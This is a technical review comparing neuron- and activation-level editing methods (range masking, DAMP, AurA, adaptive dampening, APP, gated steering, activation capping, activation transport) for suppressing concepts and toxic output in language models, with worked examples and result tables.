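|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| 1.2 | 73.0% | 93.4% | 91.7% |
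| 2.4 | 61.3% | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| 3.0 | 59.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 4.5 | 59.7% | 88.0% | 85.8% |

Widening the window from 2.4 to 4.5 lowers target accuracy by less than two more points but lowers accuracy on the other topics by five, so there is little reason to go beyond 2.5. The case against a narrower window is weaker. Confidence on the other topics falls from the start, well before accuracy does, so a narrower window would prevent some of this loss, which the accuracy figures don't show. The sweep evidently used a milder setting than the main experiment, in which GPT-2's target accuracy fell to about 10%.

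A later test on Llama suggests that a narrower window can work better if it covers more neurons. When Haider and colleagues compared range masking with steering, they set the window to one standard deviation and applied it to every neuron in the layer instead of the top 30%.

| Range masking on AG-News (Llama) | Target drop | Auxiliary drop | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of neurons, ±2.5 | 93.5 points | 48.4 points | 1.0 |
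| All neurons, ±1 | 93.1 points | 30.1 points | 0.6 |

The removal is almost identical, and both kinds of damage are about 40% smaller. Haider and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it isn't strict, because the unmodified model was less confident in the second experiment, so the prompts or examples must have differed. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that many light cuts can do less damage than a few heavy ones. The cuts here are light because each neuron is zeroed less often, without any scaling.

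### Which layer

The same window can work well in one layer and badly in another. In GPT-2's first layer, 79% of neurons pass the 10% test for normality, compared with 99% in the last. More importantly, the curves for different topics overlap almost completely in the early layers. They begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart after that, which fits the usual view that early layers represent word-level detail and later ones represent meaning.

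Haider and colleagues then masked the top 20% of neurons in each of GPT-2's twelve layers in turn, using the Emotions data. The table shows the drops in percentage points, averaged over the six emotions.

| Layer | Whole-neuron: target | Whole-neuron: auxiliary | Range: target | Range: auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 84 | 51 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 | 77 | 38 | 38 |
| 9 | 51 | 44 | 57 | 44 |
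| 10 | 43 | 14 | 53 | 23 |
| 12 | 57 | 6 | 57 | 5 |

In layers 3 and 6, both methods harm the other emotions at least as much as the target, and range masking does less damage mainly because it has a weaker effect on all emotions, including the target. Only masking in the last layer removes the target emotion with little harm to the others, and the two methods perform practically equally there. In this experiment, the choice of layer therefore mattered far more than whether masking was limited to a window of activation values.

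Haider and colleagues ran their main experiments near the end of the network for this reason, and Fereidouni and colleagues intervened after the final block. An edit this late may stop the model from naming a topic without affecting its stored knowledge of that topic, because every earlier layer still processes the concept as before. The measured removal still looks strong, because almost nothing after the edit can undo it.

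### The same cut with and without a window

Range masking and whole-neuron masking act on the same neurons and replace activations with zero. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of masking only a range of each neuron's activations, separately from the effect of reducing activations instead of zeroing them. The table gives the results for Llama, which had a perplexity of 7.007 and an MMLU score of 53% before masking.

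| Dataset | Masking | Target drop (points) | Auxiliary drop (points) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Whole-neuron | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.757 | 51.0% |
| AG-News | Range | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.022 | 53.3% |
| Emotions | Whole-neuron | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.630 | 52.6% |
| Emotions | Range | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.063 | 52.6% |
| DBPedia-14 | Whole-neuron | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.230 | 50.7% |
| DBPedia-14 | Range | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.903 | 53.5% |

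Confining a hard cut to a range of activation values avoids about four-fifths of the rise in perplexity on each dataset. The target drops with and without the range are within a point of each other, so the smaller rise is not explained by range masking removing less.

Range masking protects the auxiliary concepts much less, avoiding only about a quarter of the damage on AG-News and DBPedia-14 and 15% on Emotions, the dataset with the most overlap. Afterward, Llama classified only 23% of the other emotions correctly, while guessing would give 17%.

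The gap between the two kinds of protection probably comes from where the activations fall relative to the target's window. Auxiliary examples have the same prompt format as target examples and appear at the same point in the text, so their activations tend to fall inside the window. Encyclopedia text is less similar to either kind of example, so more of its activations should fall outside.

Fereidouni and colleagues, some of whom also worked on range masking, repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and found a stronger version of the same pattern. Two of their datasets label single words, one by part of speech and the other by type of name, such as person or place.

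| Dataset | Target drop: whole / range | Auxiliary drop: whole / range | Rise in perplexity: whole / range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 71.0 / 69.9 | 59.4 / 54.7 | 22.9 / 2.3 |
| AG-News | 28.4 / 27.6 | 18.7 / 19.4 | 16.9 / 1.0 |
| Emotions | 12.6 / 12.5 | 8.7 / 8.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 |
| DBPedia-14 | 36.4 / 35.7 | 19.4 / 18.9 | 10.9 / 0.7 |
| Names | 25.9 / 25.9 | 12.5 / 12.4 | 23.6 / 2.0 |

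The window prevented at least 90% of the rise in perplexity, but it barely helped the auxiliary concepts on four of the five datasets.

Range masking has a larger advantage over whole-neuron masking when concepts are easier to tell apart. In GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, whole-neuron masking lowered auxiliary accuracy by 15.4 points and range masking lowered it by 1.5, while target accuracy fell by 81.0 and 78.2 points respectively. In the Llama pronoun test, which ranked neurons by differences, both methods lowered target accuracy by an average of 73 points. Auxiliary accuracy fell by 24 points with whole-neuron masking and 6 with range masking, and perplexity rose by 2.0 and 0.6 respectively. When the concepts were positive and negative film reviews, range masking reduced Llama's auxiliary drop by less than two points.

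Accuracy also does not always reflect damage to a model's confidence. On AG-News, range masking reduced GPT-2's auxiliary accuracy by nine points less than whole-neuron masking did, but it reduced the model's confidence in the correct auxiliary labels by 22 points, compared with 16 for whole-neuron masking. Most of this drop came from a single target topic, science and technology. When that topic was the target, confidence on the other three fell by 51 points with range masking and by 4 with whole-neuron masking.

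Masking neurons only within a window of activation values also makes the number of neurons masked less critical. When Haider and colleagues completely masked a growing share of GPT-2's neurons, accuracy collapsed once the share passed about 50%. With range masking, accuracy declined gradually, even when they extended it to every neuron. Suau and colleagues hoped to get this tolerance by scaling activations, but range masking provides it while still setting activations to zero.

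### Gating by input

A window is applied to each neuron separately, whereas a gate can use the whole activation vector to detect whether the unwanted behaviour is present, and leave the vector unchanged if it is not. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) adds such a gate to existing steering methods.

They use three small sets of text. For toxic language, these were 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless ones that represent the wanted behaviour, and 32 more harmless ones that the edit should leave alone. For every layer, they average the activation vectors over each sentence and train a simple classifier to tell the toxic sentences from the ones to be left alone. Its output h, a number between 0 and 1, estimates how toxic a vector looks. While the model runs, the classifier scores every token, and the edit mixes the original vector with the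 steered one:

new vector = (1 − h) × old vector + h × steered vector

If the steering method set the vector to zero, it would be graded suppression with a retained fraction of 1 − h. The fraction would depend on the whole vector instead of one neuron's value.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate with three steering methods. CAA adds a fixed vector, ITI pushes activations across a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS learns a transformation that makes the activations for toxic text resemble those for harmless text. They also tested CAST, an older method whose gate is either fully on or fully off. For each method, they looked for the setting that gave the least toxic output while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

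| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with the gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with the gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate reduced toxicity in all nine comparisons, with similar effects on perplexity and MMLU. In the smaller Qwen model, CAA took perplexity from 13.65 to 14.27 and MMLU from 60.8% to 60.0%, compared with 14.16 and 59.8% with the gate. Every method had the same limit on harm, so the gain can't come from weaker steering. If anything, the gate permits stronger steering, because the edit leaves harmless tokens almost unchanged. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that strengths of around 2 suited gated steering, whereas 1 is usual without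 a gate. One reason is that toxic and harmless tokens are further apart than toxic and harmless sentences, because averaging over a sentence dilutes the difference. In Gemma, the distance between tokens was 2.84 times as large.

CAST's on/off gate beat two of the three graded versions on the larger Qwen model but did much worse than all three on Gemma. CAST also detects the unwanted behaviour differently from the graded versions, so we can't tell from these figures whether a graded gate is better than a hard one.

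The edit's location within the layer also mattered. On Gemma, ungated ITI raised perplexity from 14.81 to 16.79 when applied to the attention output and to 34.08 when applied to the MLP output. The gate lowered these to 15.23 and 27.33, so editing the MLP output with the gate still raised perplexity much more than editing the attention output without it.

If the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of text, its output stays near 0.5 and the edit becomes ordinary steering at half strength. The method also assumes that a linear boundary can separate them. The classifier is trained on labels for whole sentences because nobody has marked which words make a sentence toxic. Its scores for single tokens are therefore an extrapolation.

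Haider and colleagues tried a simpler combination. They steered Llama away from a news topic but changed only the vector components that fell within the topic's activation window.

| Steering on AG-News | Target drop | Auxiliary drop | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component | 98.5 points | 24.4 points | 4.1 |
| Only components in the window | 97.5 points | 25.9 points | 1.3 |

Again, the window prevented about two-thirds of the rise in perplexity but, overall, none of the loss in auxiliary accuracy. It raised accuracy on the other topics when the target was world news or sport and lowered it when the target was business or technology.

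### Acting only outside the normal range

Range masking changes only activations near the target's mean, while activation capping changes only extreme ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use capping to keep chatbots in their usual role as helpful assistants, because models that drift into other characters are more likely to give harmful answers.

The Assistant Axis is a direction in the residual stream rather than a single neuron. To find it, researchers had each model answer 240 questions normally and again while playing 275 characters, such as a jester or a ghost. They averaged the activation vectors for each set of answers, then subtracted the role-playing average from the normal one to get the axis. A vector's projection onto this axis is a single number that is high when the model behaves like its usual self and low when it is in character.

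Capping sets a minimum for the projection:

new vector = old vector − axis × min(projection − cap, 0)

Suppose the axis has length 1 and the cap is 5. A vector with a projection of 8 gives min(3, 0) = 0 and doesn't change. A vector with a projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the edit adds two units of the axis to bring the projection up to 5. This is a hard edit because it sets every projection below 5 to exactly 5. It has no jump at the threshold, which is unusual for a hard method. The values closest to normal change the least, so a projection of 4.9 moves by only 0.1.

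Lu and colleagues tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the recorded projections and found the best balance at the 25th. Capping one layer was not enough, and they got the best results by capping layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, on every token.

They measured damage to the model's abilities with four tests: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. They measured the benefit with 1,100 prompts that use a character to coax the model into answering a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss of overall performance on the four tests, and some settings improved the scores slightly. But they chose the best setting using these same measures, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

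The two methods act on opposite parts of the range because researchers know different things in each case. For a news topic, they have examples of what they want to remove, so they can find its typical activations and suppress those. The characters a chatbot might slip into are too many and too varied for that approach. Its normal behaviour has a known range, so it makes sense to leave that range alone and correct whatever falls outside it. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when its projection was at the assistant end of the axis, which supports this choice.

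Capping still affects some normal behaviour. Lu and colleagues note that the best cap is close to the average projection of the model's ordinary answers. If those projections are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the cap and are raised slightly. The cap also applies to harmless characters. An angel is about as far from the assistant as a demon, though the demon gives harmful answers more often. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, where a cap is most likely to interfere.

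A cap also depends on the text used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary answers in another language have projections below the English cap, capping alters them even though the model has not drifted. The windows in range masking may have the same weakness, because their means and standard deviations come from one dataset in one prompt format. A concept's activations could fall outside its window in a different kind of text.

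## Choosing the scaling function

After choosing which neurons and activations to suppress, researchers must decide how much of each activation to keep. The main graded methods multiply the original activation, x, by a retained fraction, but they set that fraction in different ways.

| Method | Retained fraction | What the fraction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP | A constant, usually 0.5 | Nothing: it is the same for every selected neuron |
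| AurA | 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5) | How well the neuron detects the target |
| Adaptive dampening | β × (distance of x from μ) ÷ 2.5σ, with β = 0.5 | How close the activation is to the target's mean |
| Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP) | 1 − probability that x came from the target | How the activation's likelihood compares across concepts |

DAMP and AurA scale every activation of a selected neuron. Adaptive dampening and APP scale only activations between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on examples of the target.

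### One fraction for the whole neuron

DAMP, the simplest method, ranks neurons by AUROC and multiplies the activations of the top k by a constant on every token. Suau and colleagues expected scaling to disrupt the model less than zeroing, which would let them suppress more neurons.

The drawback is that both k and the constant need tuning for each model. They tried constants from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found 0.5 a good compromise. Mistral-7B, however, did best at 0, which zeroes the activations. Haider and colleagues also use 0.5.

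AurA needs neither setting. It works as follows:

1. Run 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments through the model.
2. For each neuron, record its highest activation in each comment, before the layer applies its nonlinear function.
3. Use these values to compute the neuron's AUROC for toxicity.
4. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's activation on every token by 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron that detects toxicity no better than chance keeps its whole activation, and a perfect detector's activation drops to zero. If the activations for toxic and non-toxic text are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the retained fraction is 0.48 when the means are one standard deviation apart, 0.16 at two and 0.03 at three. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, AurA hardly affected most neurons, and even the best detectors kept roughly 0.2 to 0.3 of their activation.

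The method ignores neurons that are reliably less active on toxic text. Their AUROC is close to 0, so they carry as much information about toxicity as neurons that score close to 1. Ignoring them makes sense for a method that can only scale activations down, because reducing a positive activation would move it closer to the values typical of toxic text.

A bigger limitation is that DAMP and AurA reduce a neuron's activation by the same proportion for every concept that uses it. AurA reduces activations most in the neurons that best separate the target from other text. The activations of these neurons would also make it easiest to suppress the target without suppressing other concepts.

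### Scaling towards a value other than zero

Multiplying an activation by a fraction moves it towards zero, which may be the wrong direction. Suppose a neuron averages −1 on toxic text and −4 on harmless text. AurA scales it down because it is more active on toxic text. But halving −1 gives −0.5, which is further from the harmless average.

One solution is to pull the activation towards the neuron's mean on text without the target, using the mixing formula given earlier. This is an example of an affine map, which multiplies the activation by one number and adds another:

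new activation = w × old activation + c

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) shows that many earlier methods have this form. The table shows the results of applying several such maps to a neuron with a mean activation of 10 on the target concept and 6 on an auxiliary concept, and a standard deviation of 2 on both. The number after ± is the standard deviation after the map is applied.

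| Method | w | c | Target becomes | Auxiliary becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the auxiliary mean | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DAMP at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| AurA | 0.16 | 0 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |
| Pull halfway to 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 ± 1 | 6 ± 1 |
| Subtract 4 | 1 | −4 | 6 ± 2 | 2 ± 2 |

AurA lowers the target's mean well below the auxiliary mean, to a value that would be unusual for either concept. Pulling each activation halfway to the auxiliary mean of 6 keeps that mean unchanged and preserves some of the differences between examples, but it lowers the target's mean only to 8.

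Rodríguez and colleagues choose w and c so that activations on unwanted text become distributed like those on wanted text. They call this activation transport, after optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. For each neuron, they:

1. average the activation over the tokens of each sentence, in equal numbers of unwanted and wanted sentences;
2. sort both lists from lowest to highest and pair the values by rank;
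3. fit a straight line that predicts the wanted value in each pair from the unwanted one, with the least squared error.

If a is an unwanted value and b is the wanted value paired with it, the slope and constant are:

- w = sum of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b) ÷ sum of (a − mean of a)²
- c = mean of b − w × mean of a

The paper prints the squared deviations of b in the denominator instead. This is probably a misprint, because that slope doesn't minimise the squared error and would widen the distribution when it should narrow it.

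When both distributions are normal, w is the wanted standard deviation divided by the unwanted one. In the example they are equal, so the map subtracts 4, as in the table's last row. If the wanted standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, w would be 0.5 and c would be 1, and the unwanted activations would be mapped to a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The data therefore determine the amount of scaling. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations for toxic and harmless text differ in Gemma-2-2B, so subtracting a constant would leave the wrong spread.

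A strength setting, λ, controls how far each activation moves:

new activation = (1 − λ) × old activation + λ × mapped activation

Setting λ = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and λ = 1 applies the full change. In the example, λ = 0.5 would subtract 2 instead of 4. Unlike λ, ordinary steering strengths have no natural maximum.

Transport can still damage the auxiliary concept. Subtracting 4 lowers the target's mean to 6, but it also lowers the auxiliary mean from 6 to 2. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues apply the map only between the lowest and highest activations they saw on unwanted text, because a line fitted to a few hundred samples is unreliable outside that range. This restriction would hardly protect the auxiliary concept here, because with several hundred samples the range would run from about 4 to 16, which includes 84% of auxiliary activations.

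The map therefore needs a way to detect when the target is present. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' classifier gate can do this, and they also trained the gate and the affine map together. When they trained only on unwanted text, the gate moved close to 1 on every token, which amounts to steering without a gate. They added a penalty for changing activations on text that the edit should leave alone.

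Editing one layer changes what later layers compute, so when several layers are edited, statistics collected from the unmodified model may no longer fit. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place. *LinEAS* (2025) fits the maps for all layers jointly. The means and densities behind adaptive dampening and APP would have the same problem, but the methods' developers edited only one layer at a time.

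### Fractions that depend on the activation

Haider and colleagues designed adaptive dampening because DAMP and mean replacement apply the same rule to every activation in the window. They wanted to suppress an activation more strongly the closer it is to the target's mean:

new activation = β × (distance of x from μ) ÷ 2.5σ × x

The retained fraction is 0 at the mean and rises linearly to β at both edges of the window. They set β to 0.5 for every neuron, though they suggest it could vary with the information each neuron carries. For the example neuron, the window runs from 5 to 15 and the retained fraction is 0.1 times the distance from 10. An activation of 13 therefore keeps 30% of its value and becomes 3.9.

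Adaptive dampening suppresses activations more than a β of 0.5 suggests. It retains nothing of an activation at the mean, and most activations are close to the mean. If they are normally distributed, those in the window lie 0.77 standard deviations from the mean on average, so the average retained fraction is 0.5 × 0.77 ÷ 2.5, or about 15%. This is close to AurA's 16% for the same neuron, and a much stronger suppression than DAMP at 0.5.

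APP also uses the activations of the other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues wanted to suppress values that are specific to the target and leave more of those that other concepts also produce. They estimate a density for each concept, meaning how often the neuron takes values near x on examples of that concept. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability of the target = target's density at x ÷ sum of all concepts' densities at x

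The retained fraction is 1 minus this probability. For the example neuron, with one target and one auxiliary concept, this fraction simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(x − 8)). At an activation of 8, halfway between the means, the two concepts are equally likely and APP keeps half of the activation. Above 8, the fraction falls quickly. Outside the window, APP leaves activations unchanged because too few examples fall there to estimate the densities reliably.

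The formula assumes that every concept is equally common before the activation is known. If a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept, they carry no information about the target, and the formula gives the target a probability of 1 divided by the number of concepts. APP therefore removes 50% of the activation with two concepts, 25% with four news topics and 7% with 14 encyclopedia categories, whereas AurA would leave it unchanged. Fereidouni and colleagues apply APP to every neuron in the layer, so these cuts may add up.

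The probabilities also cover only the concepts in the dataset. Given a recipe, APP would still divide the whole probability among world news, sports, business and technology. A better estimate for general use would need a category for text on other topics, with a probability that reflects how common such text is.

### One neuron under each method

The table gives the new activation for seven inputs to the example neuron. The last two columns show affine maps that act on every input.

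| Input | Range masking | DAMP | AurA | Adaptive dampening | APP | Halfway to 6 | Subtract 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.03 | 10 | 10 |
| 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.6 | 11.1 |

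Some of these inputs are much more common than others, so a fairer way to measure the methods' strength is to average the retained fraction over each concept's normal distribution, including activations outside the window.

| Method | Average fraction kept, target | Average fraction kept, auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Range masking | 1% | 31% |
| AurA | 16% | 16% |
| Adaptive dampening | 16% | 52% |
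| APP | 23% | 78% |
| DAMP at 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Adaptive dampening and AurA cut the target equally on average, but adaptive dampening keeps more than three times as much of the auxiliary signal. Much of this advantage comes from the window, since 31% of auxiliary activations are below 5 and are not dampened at all. APP keeps the most auxiliary signal, though it also keeps more of the target than adaptive dampening does. These figures describe one neuron with ideal distributions, so they can't predict how well each method removes a concept from a whole model.

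### Typical of the target or distinctive of it

Activations of 6 and 14 are equally far from the target's mean, so adaptive dampening keeps 40% of each. But an activation of 6, the auxiliary concept's mean, is about seven times as likely on auxiliary text as on target text, while an activation of 14 is about 400 times as likely on target text as on auxiliary text. APP keeps 88% of the first and 0.2% of the second.

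Adaptive dampening uses only the target's mean and standard deviation, so it can measure how typical an activation is of the target but not how distinctive it is, as APP does. Activations far above the target's mean may be the strongest signs of the target, yet adaptive dampening suppresses them least.

The two measures agree better when other concepts lie on both sides of the target. This may be the case for neuron 2587 from the start of the report, because its highest activations on business news shift towards technology and its lowest towards world news. Suppose the example neuron also responds to a third concept, with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. APP then keeps 21% of an input of 10 and 88% of an input of 6 or 14. Like adaptive dampening, it now cuts most at the target's mean and less on either side.

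Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with steering in *GAPS*. They started with CAST, which switches steering on or off for a whole token, and added a separate gate for each neuron. One version steers a neuron only if its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the unwanted concept. The other steers it only if its activation is more likely under the unwanted concept than under the wanted one, using a normal distribution fitted to each concept's activations. For the example neuron, the first gate would be open at activations from 5 to 15, and the second at activations above 8.

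They compared the methods under the same limits on general damage. The table gives the share of toxic continuations and, for seven concepts such as football and clouds, how often the concept still appeared relative to the unsteered model. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Gate on each neuron | Toxicity, Gemma-3 (4B) | Toxicity, Qwen-3 (1.7B) | Concepts, Gemma-3 | Concepts, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
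| None | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65% | 67% |
| Near the unwanted mean | 4.5% | 2.5% | 62% | 71% |
| More likely to be unwanted | 3.1% | 2.2% | 46% | 62% |

The likelihood gate did best in all four cases, while the window gate did worse than no neuron gate in two of them. This supports choosing activations that are distinctive of the target over those that are only close to its mean. But both gates are either open or closed, so gradual scaling can't explain the advantage.

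The full GAPS method also leaves out neurons that barely separate the two concepts. With 700 examples of each concept, it keeps only neurons with an AUROC below about 0.39 or above 0.61. AurA ignores the low-AUROC neurons, which are less active on unwanted text, but GAPS can use them because steering can raise an activation as well as lower it.

### Jumps at the window's edge

The worked table also shows sudden changes between inputs of 14 and 15.1. They happen because the three window methods leave everything above 15 unchanged.

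| Method | Just inside the lower edge → just outside | Just inside the upper edge → just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Range masking | 0 → 5 | 0 → 15 |
| Adaptive dampening | 2.5 → 5 | 7.5 → 15 |
| APP | 4.8 → 5 | 0.01 → 15 |

Adaptive dampening halves both of range masking's jumps. APP almost removes the lower jump, but its upper jump is nearly as large as range masking's, because APP's retained fraction approaches zero as the target becomes more likely, then returns to 1 at the upper edge of the range. APP therefore leaves the highest activations unchanged, even though they are the most distinctive of the target.

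Only about 0.6% of the target's activations are above the window, so the effect on a single neuron is small. But if a thousand suppressed neurons behaved like this one, an average of about six per target example would pass an activation above the window at full strength.

Setting β to 1 removes the jumps from adaptive dampening, because the retained fraction then reaches 1 at the edges. It also doubles the average fraction kept inside the window, to about 31%, so the cut is weaker. Another option is to keep β at 1 and square the relative distance from the mean:

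retained fraction = (distance of x from μ ÷ 2.5σ)²

This curve also reaches 1 at the edges, but it stays low over a wider range around the mean. For normally distributed data, it keeps about 15% on average inside the window, the same as adaptive dampening at β = 0.5. Strong suppression therefore doesn't require a jump at the edges, although Haider and colleagues did not test this curve.

For APP, the obvious solution is to remove the upper edge when no other concept has higher activations. The likelihood gate in GAPS has no window, but normal curves can be misleading at extreme values. If the auxiliary standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, an activation of 20 would be about 300 times as likely under the auxiliary concept, even though it is much closer to the target's mean. The gate would close, and the activation would pass unchanged. Keeping the retained fraction constant above the upper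 edge, at its value on that edge, would avoid both the jump and this error, provided that no auxiliary concept lies above the target.

### When a higher input gives a lower output

DAMP, AurA and the affine maps with a positive w always give a higher output for a higher input, but adaptive dampening doesn't. As the example neuron's input rises from 5 to 10, its output falls from 2.5 to 0, and then it rises again. Inputs of 6 and 12 both become 2.4, so a later layer receives the same value from this neuron whether the original was the auxiliary average or a clear sign of the target.

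APP reverses the order over a wider range. Its output peaks at 5.3, for an input of about 6.3, and then falls almost to zero at 15. An auxiliary example at 6 therefore has a much higher output than a target example at 14. This is partly what removal is meant to achieve, but the new value of 0.03 is also three standard deviations below the auxiliary mean. Such a value may disrupt a later layer even though it no longer signals the target.

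Both problems come partly from scaling towards zero. The size of the cut and the value it moves towards are separate choices, so APP's retained fraction, r, could be combined with the auxiliary mean:

new activation = r × old activation + (1 − r) × 6

For the example neuron, inputs from 5 to 15 would then give outputs between about 5 and 7, close to the auxiliary average. The output would still not rise steadily with the input, but it would stay within the neuron's ordinary range.

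### Running costs

Researchers can build AurA into the model's weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b. Each neuron has its own row in W and constant in b, so multiplying both by the retained fraction scales the neuron's output on every token. The edited model runs at its original speed and needs no extra code. The same calculation works for DAMP. An affine map requires only one more step, adding c to the scaled constant.

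Scaling a neuron through its weights works only when the neuron is the output of a linear layer. A position in the residual stream is a running sum of many outputs, so it has no single weight row to scale. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore had to multiply activations at run time when they applied AurA there. A linear layer also cannot follow one rule inside a range and another outside it, so range masking, adaptive dampening and APP all need a run-time check. Affine transport needs one too if it acts only within the observed range.

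| Method | Stored for each neuron | Extra work for each activation |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP, AurA or an unrestricted affine map, built into the weights | Nothing extra | None |
| Affine map within a range | 4 numbers | Two comparisons, a multiplication and an addition |
| Range masking | 2 numbers | Two comparisons |
| Adaptive dampening | 2 numbers | Two comparisons and some simple arithmetic |
| APP with histograms | At least 2,048 numbers per concept | 2,048 density calculations per concept |
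| APP with normal curves | 2 numbers per concept | One density calculation per concept |

These methods mostly add little memory or computation. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that affine maps for 52 layers of Gemma-2-2B take up 0.91 megabytes, and the range limits another 0.91. The gate from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues takes two operations per position in the vector, plus two more. With Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 positions, that is 4,610 operations per token in each edited layer, a tiny fraction of the layer's own computation.

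APP is the exception. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate each density with a smoothed histogram of 2,048 bins and compare every activation with every bin. With four news topics, one layer of Gemma-2-2B needs about 19 million stored counts and as many calculations for each edited token. With 14 encyclopedia categories, it needs about 66 million of each. They acknowledge that using more bins makes APP more accurate but slower.

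Normal curves would reduce the storage for the four news topics to about 18,000 numbers. In GAPS, Fereidouni and colleagues use such curves for two other reasons. Histograms are unreliable with few examples, and they add computation for each token. Calculating APP's retained fractions in advance could also reduce this computation. Each neuron's fraction depends only on its activation, so a single table lookup could replace the density calculations.

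The methods also differ in the examples they need. Adaptive dampening can calculate its window from examples of the target alone. AurA also needs text without the target, but that text doesn't have to be sorted by topic. APP needs labelled examples of every concept it should protect, and it can't account for concepts missing from those examples.

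## Tests on toxic language

The original evidence that scaling neurons works better than zeroing them comes from Suau and colleagues' tests of DAMP and AurA. AurA reduced toxic language more than zeroing did in five of seven models, but zeroing reduced it more in the other two, Mistral-7B and Llama 2.

### How they measured toxicity

The seven models have between 1.5 and 40 billion parameters. After scoring each model's neurons by AUROC, Suau and colleagues tested the edited models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,000 text openings that can prompt a model to produce toxic language. Each model continued 5,000 openings 25 times each, and a classifier checked the continuations for toxicity.

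The toxicity score is the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so it is much higher than the share of continuations that were toxic. If every opening were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, a score of 0.38 would mean that only about 2% of continuations were toxic.

The researchers measured harm to general performance by perplexity on Wikipedia and by average accuracy on five tests: PIQA (physical common sense), SIQA (social situations), TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods) and HellaSwag (predicting what happens next).

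For zeroing, they tried different numbers of neurons in each model and reported the lowest toxicity that raised perplexity by less than 2.

### Scaling against zeroing in MPT-7B

The most detailed comparison uses MPT-7B, which starts with a toxicity score of 0.333 and a perplexity of 5.98. A reduction of 2 times means the score halved.

| Method | Neurons changed | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
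|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Best number | 1.1 times | +0.06 |
| DAMP with the best constant | Best number | 2.3 times | +0.92 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times | +0.34 |
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| DAMP with the best constant | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |

Zeroing removed little toxicity here, although it raised perplexity by much less than the limit of 2. Zeroing more neurons didn't help, because beyond about 2,000 neurons, toxicity started to rise along with perplexity. DAMP kept a better balance between toxicity and perplexity up to about 4,000 neurons, as Suau and colleagues had hoped. This fits the argument that many small reductions in activation do less damage than a few large ones. Weaker suppression can't explain the better balance, because DAMP removed more toxicity than zeroing did.

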